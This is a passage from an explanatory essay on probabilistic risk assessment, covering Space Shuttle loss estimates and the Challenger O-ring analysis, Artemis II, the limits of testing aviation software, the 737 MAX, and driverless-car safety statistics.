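In 2004 George Apostolakis, an American specialist in the field, defended PRA but not the overall risk figures it produces. According to Rae and colleagues, he argued that trying to quantify risk helps engineers set priorities among accident scenarios, combine knowledge from different disciplines, communicate, and see where they need more research. Rae and colleagues find this plausible but untested. They think PRA probably helps people design safer systems when it is done well, but admit they cannot show this.

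In the imaginary plant with two generators, the calculation could help managers choose between buying a third generator and adding a second fuel tank. A third generator would only reduce the chance of losing emergency power from 6 in 10,000 to about 5 in 10,000. Three independent failures would coincide only once in a million demands, but water in the shared fuel would stop all three generators. A second fuel tank would reduce the chance to about 1 in 10,000 and might well cost less. The tank would still be the better choice if the true chance of bad fuel were half or double the estimate, though not if it were a hundred times smaller.

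The calculation also makes assumptions visible, so other people can dispute them. The ASSURANCE organisers could see that one team had assumed 10 metres of pipe and another 1,000, because both had written the number down. They could also see which team had guessed about truck drivers, and how much the guess mattered. If the seven teams had each just described the risk as "low", the organisers could not have seen any of this. They also found that "likely event" meant different things to different teams.

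Some decisions, however, need the absolute figure. Wheatley and colleagues say that PRA is mainly valuable for its relative figures, which help engineers compare designs, but that governments and companies rely on the absolute ones because they lack a better source. As an example, they multiply a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year by an average cost to society of $100 billion per accident, which gives an expected cost of $10 million per reactor-year. This is about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, similar to the accident cost of wind and solar power and well below that of fossil fuels. At the frequency they count in the historical record, the expected cost would be about three times as high. At the frequency they cite for American reactors in the 1970s, it would be more than 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and nuclear power would compare much less well.

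The US regulator has nonetheless given PRA a larger role. Part 53, its new rule for licensing reactors, took effect in April 2026 and makes PRA central to showing that a design is safe. Companies can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52. Part 53 is open to reactors of any technology, including types with little commercial operating history. These types have had few accidents or near misses to compare with the calculation, so the regulator's reviewers will depend heavily on their own judgement of the PRA's assumptions.

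## Risk estimates for the Space Shuttle and Artemis II

NASA flew the reusable Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews of seven. *Challenger* broke up during launch in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth in 2003 because insulating foam from the fuel tank had punctured a wing during launch. Analysts estimated the chance of such a loss before the first accident, between the two accidents and at the end of the programme. The Shuttle's record comes from one type of vehicle, though NASA kept modifying it, whereas researchers studying reactors had to pool data from many designs to get a usable record.

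### Estimates before *Challenger*

In an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the high figures and the managers gave the low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

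The engineers also disagreed with one another about the main engines. NASA's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's at 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied a 1 in 500 chance of failure per engine per flight, not counting known problems that engineers had not yet solved.

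Solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's boosters, had a longer record. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design, and that special care in selecting parts and inspecting them might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so a failure rate of 1 in 50 for each means a risk of about 1 in 25 per flight.

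NASA officials replied that these were uncrewed rockets, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". They called this a difference between using numerical probabilities and engineering judgement. Feynman asked why, if NASA was relying on engineering judgement, the managers' estimate was so far from the engineers' judgement.

Benjamin and colleagues reproduce two other early estimates. Wiggins estimated the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and Weatherwax estimated it at 1 in 35. The table compares the estimates with the flight record, assuming for simplicity that the risk was the same on every flight.

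| Who made the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.00009% |
| Wiggins (highest figure) | 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 0.8% |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 79% | 39% |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 50% | 90% |

*Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it were compatible with every estimate in the table, so they could not have settled the argument. By the rule of three, they showed only that the risk was probably below 1 in 8. The Shuttle's full record rules out the managers' figure and is compatible with both the engineers' and Weatherwax's.

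NASA had no PRA of the whole Shuttle at the time. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) recall that early risk calculations at NASA had given a discouragingly small probability of mission success, and that the agency used PRA much more after *Challenger*. In place of a PRA, engineers asked how each part could fail and what the worst result would be. If the worst result was the loss of the crew or vehicle, the part went on a Critical Items List, and managers had to approve a written reason for flying with it. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) calls these methods largely qualitative and recommends adding quantitative measures. Its committee also found that the written reasons served to justify the existing design, with little effort to find ways of removing the danger. Sorting parts by worst outcome also gives the same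 label to a part likely to kill the crew and a part very unlikely to do so.

### How NASA came to accept damage

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between booster segments. The designers did not expect hot gas to erode the rings, but it did on several flights, and on one of them the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. Such a bridge would not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

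Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, so the trouble was not simply a lack of numbers. The model was a curve fitted to data from a similar material, with erosion rising as the 0.58 power of the heat. The data points ranged from half to twice the values on the curve, and the strength of the gas jet depended on unpredictable holes in the putty around the joint. Feynman objected less to making such a model than to believing its results.

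The Shuttle's main engines show how people can weaken a numerical rule without openly abandoning it. Such a rule protects a crew only if managers can't redefine what it measures whenever the schedule is tight. The original rule allowed an engine to fly for a given time only if two sample engines had run for twice that time without failing. Because NASA replaced parts so often, it then applied the rule to separate components. When cracks appeared in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the limit became 1,375 seconds rather than half that. Some people then proposed to count only a complete fracture as a failure, and by that definition no blade had ever failed. In civil aviation practice, a crack would have counted as a failure.

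### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted below-freezing temperatures for the next morning's launch. Five engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, concluded that launching would be too dangerous because cold rubber is stiff and slow to seal a gap. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and a rubber ring was damaged on that flight. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and formally recommended a delay. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar*, NASA officials challenged this on a conference call, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

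Roger Boisjoly, one of the five, later testified that NASA had asked him to quantify his concern and that he couldn't, because he had no data to do it with. He could say only that colder was worse. That night, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, which reversed the usual burden of proof. After three hours of argument, their managers overruled them and told NASA to go ahead.

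They did have more data than they used. The University of Waterloo teaches the episode to statistics students as an example of judging a trend from only part of the data. The discussion concentrated on the seven flights with damaged O-rings. Those launches ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with two damaged rings at each end of the range, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The flights without damage had launched at 66°F or above, and nobody plotted them alongside the others. Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 earlier flights for which data exist:

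| Temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| Below 66°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F and above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be 1 in 253. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the dividing line at 66°F was chosen after looking at the data, but anyone could have drawn up this table that evening. The same problem looks minor in a briefing chart published by NASA, which lists erosion in 6 of 171 joints (3.5%) and states that every one of those joints still sealed.

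### What a calculation could have added

In 1989 three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, published the analysis that the engineers had lacked. They used logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a probability that changes with some other quantity. If p is the chance that any one of the six main O-rings in the boosters' field joints suffers damage, and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the model is

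ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

The logarithm keeps p between 0 and 1 at any temperature. Fitting the model to the 23 flights in Simonoff's list gives a = 5.085 and b = −0.1156, so the odds of damage rise by about 12% for each degree of cooling.

| Temperature | Chance of damage to each O-ring | Expected number damaged, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 0.2 |
| 60°F | 14% | 0.8 |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 |
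| 31°F (*Challenger*) | 82% | 4.9 |

Each main ring had a second ring behind it, so damage to the main ring did not usually lead to disaster. Dalal and his co-authors therefore used a PRA to estimate how likely damage was to lead to the complete failure of a joint. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic failure at 31°F was at least 13%. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

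The weak point of the analysis is that 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch. The curve fits the flights between 53°F and 81°F, and the data could not show whether it kept the same shape below that. But the conclusion does not depend much on the details. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) reanalyses the same flights in two ways. One starts from an engineering judgement that the chance of at least one O-ring failing at 31°F was about 80%, and the other starts from no particular opinion. Combined with the data, they give 87% and 99%. (These are chances of damage to at least one ring, not of losing the Shuttle.)

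The statisticians knew from hindsight to study temperature, but Boisjoly and his colleagues had known this before the launch. A calculation would have given them the number they were asked for. NASA would have needed to accept only that delaying the launch until a warmer day would cut the risk several times over, not that the risk was exactly 13%.

### Recalculating the risk with hindsight

Near the end of the programme, NASA retrospectively estimated the risk of the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the latest PRA of the Shuttle, which included the causes of both accidents, to the vehicle as it had been at earlier dates. The estimated risk was close to 1 in 10 for the flights up to *Challenger*, about ten thousand times the managers' estimate and ten times the engineers'.

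Sources put the risk for the first flights at 1 in 9, 1 in 10 or 1 in 12. They seem to be quoting different versions of the study and different flights. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) repeats a newspaper's February 2011 account of an internal NASA analysis, which gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the very first flight, a figure taken from Hamlin's paper, which she presented that September. NASA's analysts had probably revised the model in between. People who say 1 in 10 may mean flights 10 to 25, or may be rounding for all 25. The estimates range from 8% to 11%, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in any such calculation.

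If the February figures were right, NASA should have expected to lose 2.6 Shuttles in its first 25 flights and had about a 25% chance of losing no more than one. It lost one. This record is consistent with the February figures but does not confirm them, because it is also consistent with the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

Hamlin found that the risk barely changed over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not addressed its main causes. It then fell by about 40% with the redesign that followed *Challenger* and by about 35% after *Columbia*. To comply with a government directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank in the late 1990s. More foam then broke off and hit the spacecraft, and the total risk rose by about 80%. Anyone who assumed that each safe flight made the next one safer would have missed this increase.

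John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, said there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. Nobody could have calculated a risk of 1 in 10 in 1981, but Ullian's count of rocket failures was enough to show that 1 in 100,000 was absurdly low.

PRAs made between the accidents were also too optimistic. In 1995, one of limited scope gave 1 in 131, and in 1998 another gave 1 in 234. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, blame much of the optimism on leaving out human causes, such as poor testing and unchecked mistakes. By 2009 the estimate was 1 in 85, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, say that this agrees well with the record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. This comparison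 is a weak test because the analysts knew about both accidents when they built the model, and they were comparing the Shuttle of 2009 with an average that included much more dangerous earlier versions.

That PRA was more useful for identifying the main sources of risk. The largest was a strike by a micrometeoroid or orbiting debris, which made up 31% of the total risk. In the previous edition, the largest had been foam and other debris at launch, at 1 in 250. That risk had since fallen to 1 in 840, partly because NASA had reduced foam loss and partly because crews could now inspect and repair the heat protection in orbit or wait for rescue.

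### A margin for risks that analysts miss

Benjamin and colleagues used Hamlin's work to estimate how much risk a good PRA would have missed. In her list of ways to lose the first Shuttle, they replaced the figures for launch debris and booster failure with much lower present-day ones, as if neither accident had revealed the danger. The total fell from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42. The actual risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have given just before the 25th flight, and about three times just before the 87th. If the actual risk in January 1986 was 1 in 10, a detailed PRA would have given about 1 in 50, which is still 2,000 times the managers' figure.

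The factor of five depends on what one thinks a careful analyst would have known in 1986. Engineers had seen the eroded O-rings, and an analyst who used Ullian's count would have estimated the risk from the boosters alone at about 1 in 25. Benjamin and colleagues call such risks "unknown or underappreciated", and the booster risk is better described as underappreciated.

They propose adding a margin for these risks to the calculated ones. Its size depends on how people develop and run the system:

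| Type of system | Margin, as a multiple of the calculated risk | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, and the risk has levelled off | 0 | All four programmes below |
| New, with little time pressure, familiar technology and safety ahead of cost | about 1 | Delta rocket |
| New, with moderate time pressure and cost at least equal to safety | about 2 | Atlas rocket |
| New technology, significant time pressure and cost at least equal to safety | about 4 | Shuttle |
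| New technology and extreme time pressure | up to 9 | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets |

For example, suppose a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a new spacecraft gives a risk of 1 in 500, and the programme resembles the Shuttle programme. The margin is four times that estimate, or 4 in 500, and adding it brings the total risk to 1 in 100. In the programmes studied, the total risk halved after about 40 flights, as engineers found and fixed the causes of failures.

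The margin suggested by Benjamin and colleagues is a more practical correction for model error than the formula of Ord and colleagues, which needs a probability that no experiment provides. The margin is based on programmes that ran long enough to reveal what their designers had missed, but there were only four of them, and it has not been tested on a fifth. It also fits those four only loosely. Delta's early record showed almost no excess over the known risks, because its designers had already replaced the parts that failed on its predecessor, yet Benjamin and colleagues still suggest a margin of 1 for programmes like it. Somebody also has to judge which row of their table a programme belongs in, which is difficult because the choice depends partly on whether managers put the schedule ahead of safety, and few will admit that they do.

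### Artemis II and the missing number

Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, was the second flight of NASA's Space Launch System rocket and the first with people aboard. Before the uncrewed first flight in 2022, NASA had put the chance of losing the Orion capsule at 1 in 125. After a two-day review in March 2026, managers declined to give a figure for the second flight. In *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*, Wattles reports the reasons given by John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team. Honeycutt said that such figures typically involve guesswork, that one earlier flight provides little data, and that he was not sure people understood what the figures meant in reality.

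Honeycutt said the chance that the mission would not go exactly as planned was probably not 1 in 50, but was probably no longer 1 in 2, as it had been on the rocket's first flight. That is very different from the chance of losing the crew. For instance, if the rocket left the capsule in the wrong orbit, the crew could abandon the trip to the Moon and come home.

Two days before Honeycutt spoke, NASA's inspector general published a report that did contain figures for the risk of losing a crew. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*, they were 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for a whole mission from launch to splashdown. They applied to the first two planned landings, not to Artemis II, which did not land. They were also thresholds, which set a limit on risk rather than estimate the actual risk.

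NASA will have to rely on calculation and judgement to check these thresholds, because showing by flight alone that the risk is below 1 in 30 would take about 90 missions without a loss. If the landing programme resembles the Shuttle's, the margin that Benjamin and colleagues propose would require a calculated risk of about 1 in 150 to keep the total risk below 1 in 30. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* reports gaps in lander testing and in the analysis of how a crew might survive an emergency. Those gaps would make any calculated figure less trustworthy.

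There is a reasonable case for withholding the risk estimate for Artemis II. People can trust an official figure more than the evidence justifies, as they did with the Shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000. A PRA also tends to underestimate the risk of a new rocket, because it describes a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already fixed. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, say that the risk on a first flight can be ten times higher than the mature figure.

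Cross and Vesely's work also weakens the argument that NASA had no basis for an estimate. They counted the first two flights of new or heavily modified American rockets from experienced developers and found 15 failures in 151 launches, or about 1 in 10. For an imaginary new rocket with two solid boosters and five liquid-fuel engines, they estimated a risk of about 1 in 7 on the first flight and 1 in 14 after one success. That halving looks too optimistic, because they had pooled first and second flights on the grounds that the two had similar records. These are chances of losing the mission, and the crew could survive a failed launch because Orion has an escape system to carry them away from the rocket. The Artemis rocket also uses engines and booster designs from the Shuttle, and Cross and Vesely would lower the estimate for parts with a good record. An analyst could have started from such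 figures and published a wide range for the risk of losing the crew, with the reasons for it.

With the figure withheld, managers still had to decide that the risk was low enough to fly, but nobody outside could compare their judgement with a threshold or with the 1 in 125 from 2022. Withholding it could also hide disagreement. In the Shuttle programme, managers' and engineers' estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, and this came out only because Feynman asked them for numbers after seven people had died. Aven's proposal to report a probability together with the strength of the knowledge behind it would have answered most of Honeycutt's objections, and seems better than giving no figure.

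NASA relied instead on judgement, and exercised it more carefully than in 1986. On the first Artemis flight, chunks of Orion's heat shield had broken off during re-entry. Like the earlier shuttles with damaged O-rings, the capsule had survived damage that its designers did not expect. This time engineers spent more than a year looking for the cause. They concluded that gas had built up inside material that was not porous enough, and they planned a steeper return path to avoid the heating that caused the build-up. Stahl (2026), in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, describes an independent review of this plan led by Paul Hill, a former director of mission operations, who had expected to reject it but was persuaded. Some outside critics, including former astronauts, thought the plan inadequate, though two of them appeared to accept it after meeting the engineers. At the final review,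 Honeycutt allowed time for anyone to object, and nobody did.

The flight could not show whether the managers had judged the risk correctly, because even a crew facing a 1 in 10 chance of death will usually come home safely. Someone who thought before the launch that the true risk was equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 125 should still give the higher figure a probability of 48% after one safe flight. NASA can learn far more from the heat shield than from the crew's survival, because the shield's condition can show whether the engineers were right about the cause of the damage.

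## How much testing aircraft and driverless cars need

NASA's limit for the first Artemis landings is a 1 in 30 chance of losing the crew. Regulators set a much stricter limit for airliners. A failure that would bring down an aircraft, such as the loss of all its flight controls, should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit from the accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. For new designs, regulators therefore allowed one accident per ten million hours from all systems together. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing by 100 gives a limit of one per billion hours for each condition, as the International Federation of Airworthiness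 explains.

The limit is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That assumes each aircraft flies 3,300 hours a year, or roughly 100 million hours in total for the fleet. If all 100 failure conditions occurred exactly as often as the limit allows, the same fleet would have about ten crashes.

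### Rules that do not depend on the calculated figure

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never relied on the calculated probability alone. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), it told manufacturers to assume that any single part could fail on any flight, however unlikely that was, and to show that the aircraft could still land safely. A manufacturer therefore can't justify a critical part that has no backup by calculating that it will almost never break.

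The FAA replaced that guidance with *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which includes an example of a hidden fault. A backup part fails four times in a million hours, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is already broken can reach 4 in 1,000. The main part has a 1 in 4 million chance of failing during a flight of two and a half hours. The chance that both are broken is therefore one in a billion per flight. The design still does not comply, because a separate rule limits the probability of a hidden fault of this kind to 1 in 1,000. The manufacturer could comply by having mechanics check the backup every 250 hours. The rule limits the added risk if the main part fails more often than estimated.

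The same guidance says that engineering and operational judgement should be the basis for showing that a design complies, and that its own methods supplement that judgement. The FAA may accept an assessment without numbers for a simple, conventional system, even if a failure would be catastrophic, but for a complex system it also expects a calculation.

### How many hours a test would take

Engineers can calculate very low failure rates for hardware by testing parts separately and combining the results in a fault tree. This works poorly for software, which does not wear out. Its faults are present from the first day and cause failures only when particular inputs trigger them. Installing a second copy of the program does not help, because it has the same faults.

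The remaining option is to run the whole program and see whether it fails. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. One computer running continuously would need about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about 3,300 hours a year, would need about 900 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a tester running one copy of the software would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

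Littlewood and Strigini asked what a tester should expect after a test without failures. For someone with no prior opinion about the program, the chance that it will run for a further t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will be failure-free, but only about a one-in-a-million chance that the next billion will. A tester who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours needs to have seen a billion already. Prior knowledge can strengthen the conclusion, as it did for the X-ray contrast agent in Winkler and colleagues' example, but the gap between the evidence and the goal is far larger here. A tester who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must have believed the odds were almost that good before the test.

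### Why fixing bugs does not shorten the test

Programmers repair faults as they find them, so a program should improve during testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from this improvement, using data from an earlier experiment. One program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 bugs were removed, but the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

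Testers find the common faults first, so each later repair takes longer and achieves less. Littlewood and Strigini report that testing a military-style command and control system for twelve times as long cut its failure rate by a factor of less than four. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only sure way to rule that out is another long test.

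### Why several versions do not rescue the claim

Some designers have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority answer. Suppose three versions run once a second, and each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. The system fails if two are wrong in the same run. If their errors are independent, this happens in about 3 runs in a trillion, or about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

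In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs each. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others, which makes failures coincide even if the teams never share a mistake. Suppose each version fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures are spread evenly across inputs, two versions fail together on 1 input in a million. But if all the failures fall within a difficult 1% of inputs, where each version fails 1 time in 10, two versions fail together on 1 input in 10,000.

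Measuring how often versions fail together takes as long as the original test. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions fail independently and calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low. Several versions are still better than one, and *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence of some gain. But nobody can show that the gain is large enough to reach a failure rate of one in a billion.

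### What regulators rely on instead

Regulators judge aircraft software mainly by how its makers wrote and checked it. The industry standard, DO-178, sets out good practice and the documents a company must produce. The committee that wrote it considered setting a limit on the probability of software errors, but decided that no available method could estimate that probability reliably. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators therefore demand a very low failure rate but certify the software by a method that cannot show it meets that rate.

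A record of good practice gives only limited support to a claim that a new system is reliable enough. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and one starts with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next attempt will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next system will not be reliable enough. The formula understates the chance of success for a method that engineers have other reasons to trust, but few companies have even ten systems whose reliability anyone has measured at this level.

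Another solution is to design the rest of the system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines, analysts could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate safeguards. As with the FAA's treatment of single failures, the regulator doesn't accept claims of reliability that nobody can demonstrate.

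Computers have since become fast enough to simulate far more flight hours. If 10,000 processors each simulated 100 hours of flight per hour, they would complete a billion hours in six weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation allows much longer tests, but the main doubt is then whether the simulated flights resemble real ones and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. This is model error again, and running the simulation for longer does not reduce it.

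Littlewood and Strigini also describe a dispute about what follows from their argument. Some engineers think that demanding probabilities for design faults wastes money and encourages self-deception. Others cite the same argument to defend DO-178 as it stands. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of practices is claiming that it makes accidents less frequent, which is a claim about probability. They would rather state how confident one can be in a failure rate, even if that confidence is low. They complain that the industry has collected little evidence on how well its recommended practices work.

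Regulators also learn from aircraft in service. A large fleet accumulates operating hours much faster than any laboratory, and a fault the designers missed may show up as a minor incident before it kills anyone. The regulator can then order an inspection, a repair or a grounding. This works only if people interpret the early events correctly and act in time, and with the Boeing 737 MAX they did neither.

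### The 737 MAX: the assumption about pilots

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically if a sensor showed the aircraft climbing too steeply. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157, and authorities grounded the 737 MAX that month, as KSL's *US House report* recounts. On both flights, MCAS received a false reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software did what its designers had specified, so a search for programming errors would not have found the problem.

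Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Regulators allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. They also require less analysis of major failures. The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing had concluded in its own hazard assessment that a reaction slower than 10 seconds could be catastrophic.

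Boeing had evidence against this assumption. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, according to the *Final Committee Report* by the Democratic majority of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. Boeing did not tell the FAA. It also had a financial reason to think that pilots needed no special preparation, since it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably.

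If Boeing had accepted the test pilot's verdict, the rule on single failures would have applied, and a system that depended on one sensor would not have met it. Nobody would have needed to know how often the sensor failed. The rule failed to protect passengers because whether it applied depended on the classification, which depended on a judgement about pilots.

### The 737 MAX: the forecast of 15 crashes

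Eight days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle the problem. In December 2018 its analysts estimated the remaining risk, assuming that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. They projected that if Boeing did not change MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes during its life, killing over 2,900 people. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, and Good Morning America as about 45. They could both be right if each aircraft flies for 30 years and Boeing delivers the fleet over 15 years.

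The projection was probably far too low. By December, at least two crews were known to have faced the fault. One landed the Lion Air aircraft safely, and the crew on its next flight crashed. If only 1 crew in 100 fails, the chance of a crash in two encounters is about 2%. This somewhat overstates the evidence against the 1-in-100 figure, because the analysts were studying the fault as a result of a crash. After the Ethiopian crash, two of the three crews had failed. At a failure rate of 1 in 10, which is still optimistic, the projection would have been about 150 crashes.

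Even the optimistic figure of 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years works out to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, or about one per 32 million flight hours. That is about 30 times the maximum rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

The FAA had already decided that Boeing must redesign MCAS, and expected the new version by July 2019. It still had to decide whether the aircraft should fly in the meantime, and on that question the same projection could be reassuring. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387, so on average about 310 were flying. At one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, the chance of another crash in those four and a half months was only about 1%. The FAA would have had to ground the fleet under a limit on risk per flight hour, but perhaps not under a limit on the number of crashes expected before the repair.

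So the error in the number contributed to the decision. With 1 pilot in 10 failing, the chance of a crash between the two dates would have been about 11%, which is much harder to accept. But the FAA's handling of the number was a separate failure, because even a better estimate would not have helped any official who did not see it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. In February 2019 he had described the Lion Air crash to the Committee's leaders as a "one-off". The FAA would not tell the Committee which senior officials had seen the projection.

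In 2020 Congress told the FAA to require manufacturers to document the pilot response times they assume, and the FAA included this in its 2024 guidance. Manufacturers still have to judge how pilots will react, but the FAA can now see the assumption and ask for a test.

### Driverless cars

Human drivers kill people often enough that a developer of driverless cars can hope to measure whether its cars do better. In the United States, about 1.09 people die on the road for every 100 million miles driven. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the rule of three to this rate and found that driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years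 to cover that distance. That is 11 million hours of driving, less than 1% of the hours the aviation target requires.

The calculation assumes no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. Injuries are much more common than deaths, with about 77 reported per 100 million miles in the same RAND calculation, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

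Driverless cars have now driven far enough to test their injury rate. Kusano and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) compared human drivers with the cars of Waymo, an American robotaxi company, over 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel. The cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, fewer that set off an airbag and fewer that caused a suspected serious injury. Injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent. Waymo's own researchers did the study using the company's mileage data, but the crash data came from federally required reports, and the human rates were for the same areas and types of road. The study is good evidence of fewer injuries where Waymo operated up to January 2025, but it provides little evidence about other companies' cars or Waymo's own in snow.

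The study does not establish a lower death rate. Human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles at the national average rate, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have had a 54% chance of causing none. Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely but not certain. Miller's objection to predicting large chemical leaks from small ones applies here too, because a driverless car might avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that makes it drive into a crowd at speed.

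Developers also change the software as the miles accumulate. Adding up the miles from all versions assumes that no update has made the cars more dangerous, while restarting the count after each update would leave too few miles to measure the death rate. Developers can reduce the problem by testing each update in simulation against earlier crashes and near misses, but this relies on the simulator being accurate.

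## Value at risk and the banking crisis of 2007–2008

A bank can compare its risk model with its traders' actual gains or losses every trading day, about 250 times a year. Engineers have far fewer chances to do this with reactors or spacecraft, and testers of aircraft software would have to wait centuries for the failures they want to count. Banks and their regulators relied heavily on these risk models, and in 2007 and 2008 several of the largest banks lost many times what had seemed plausible based on them.

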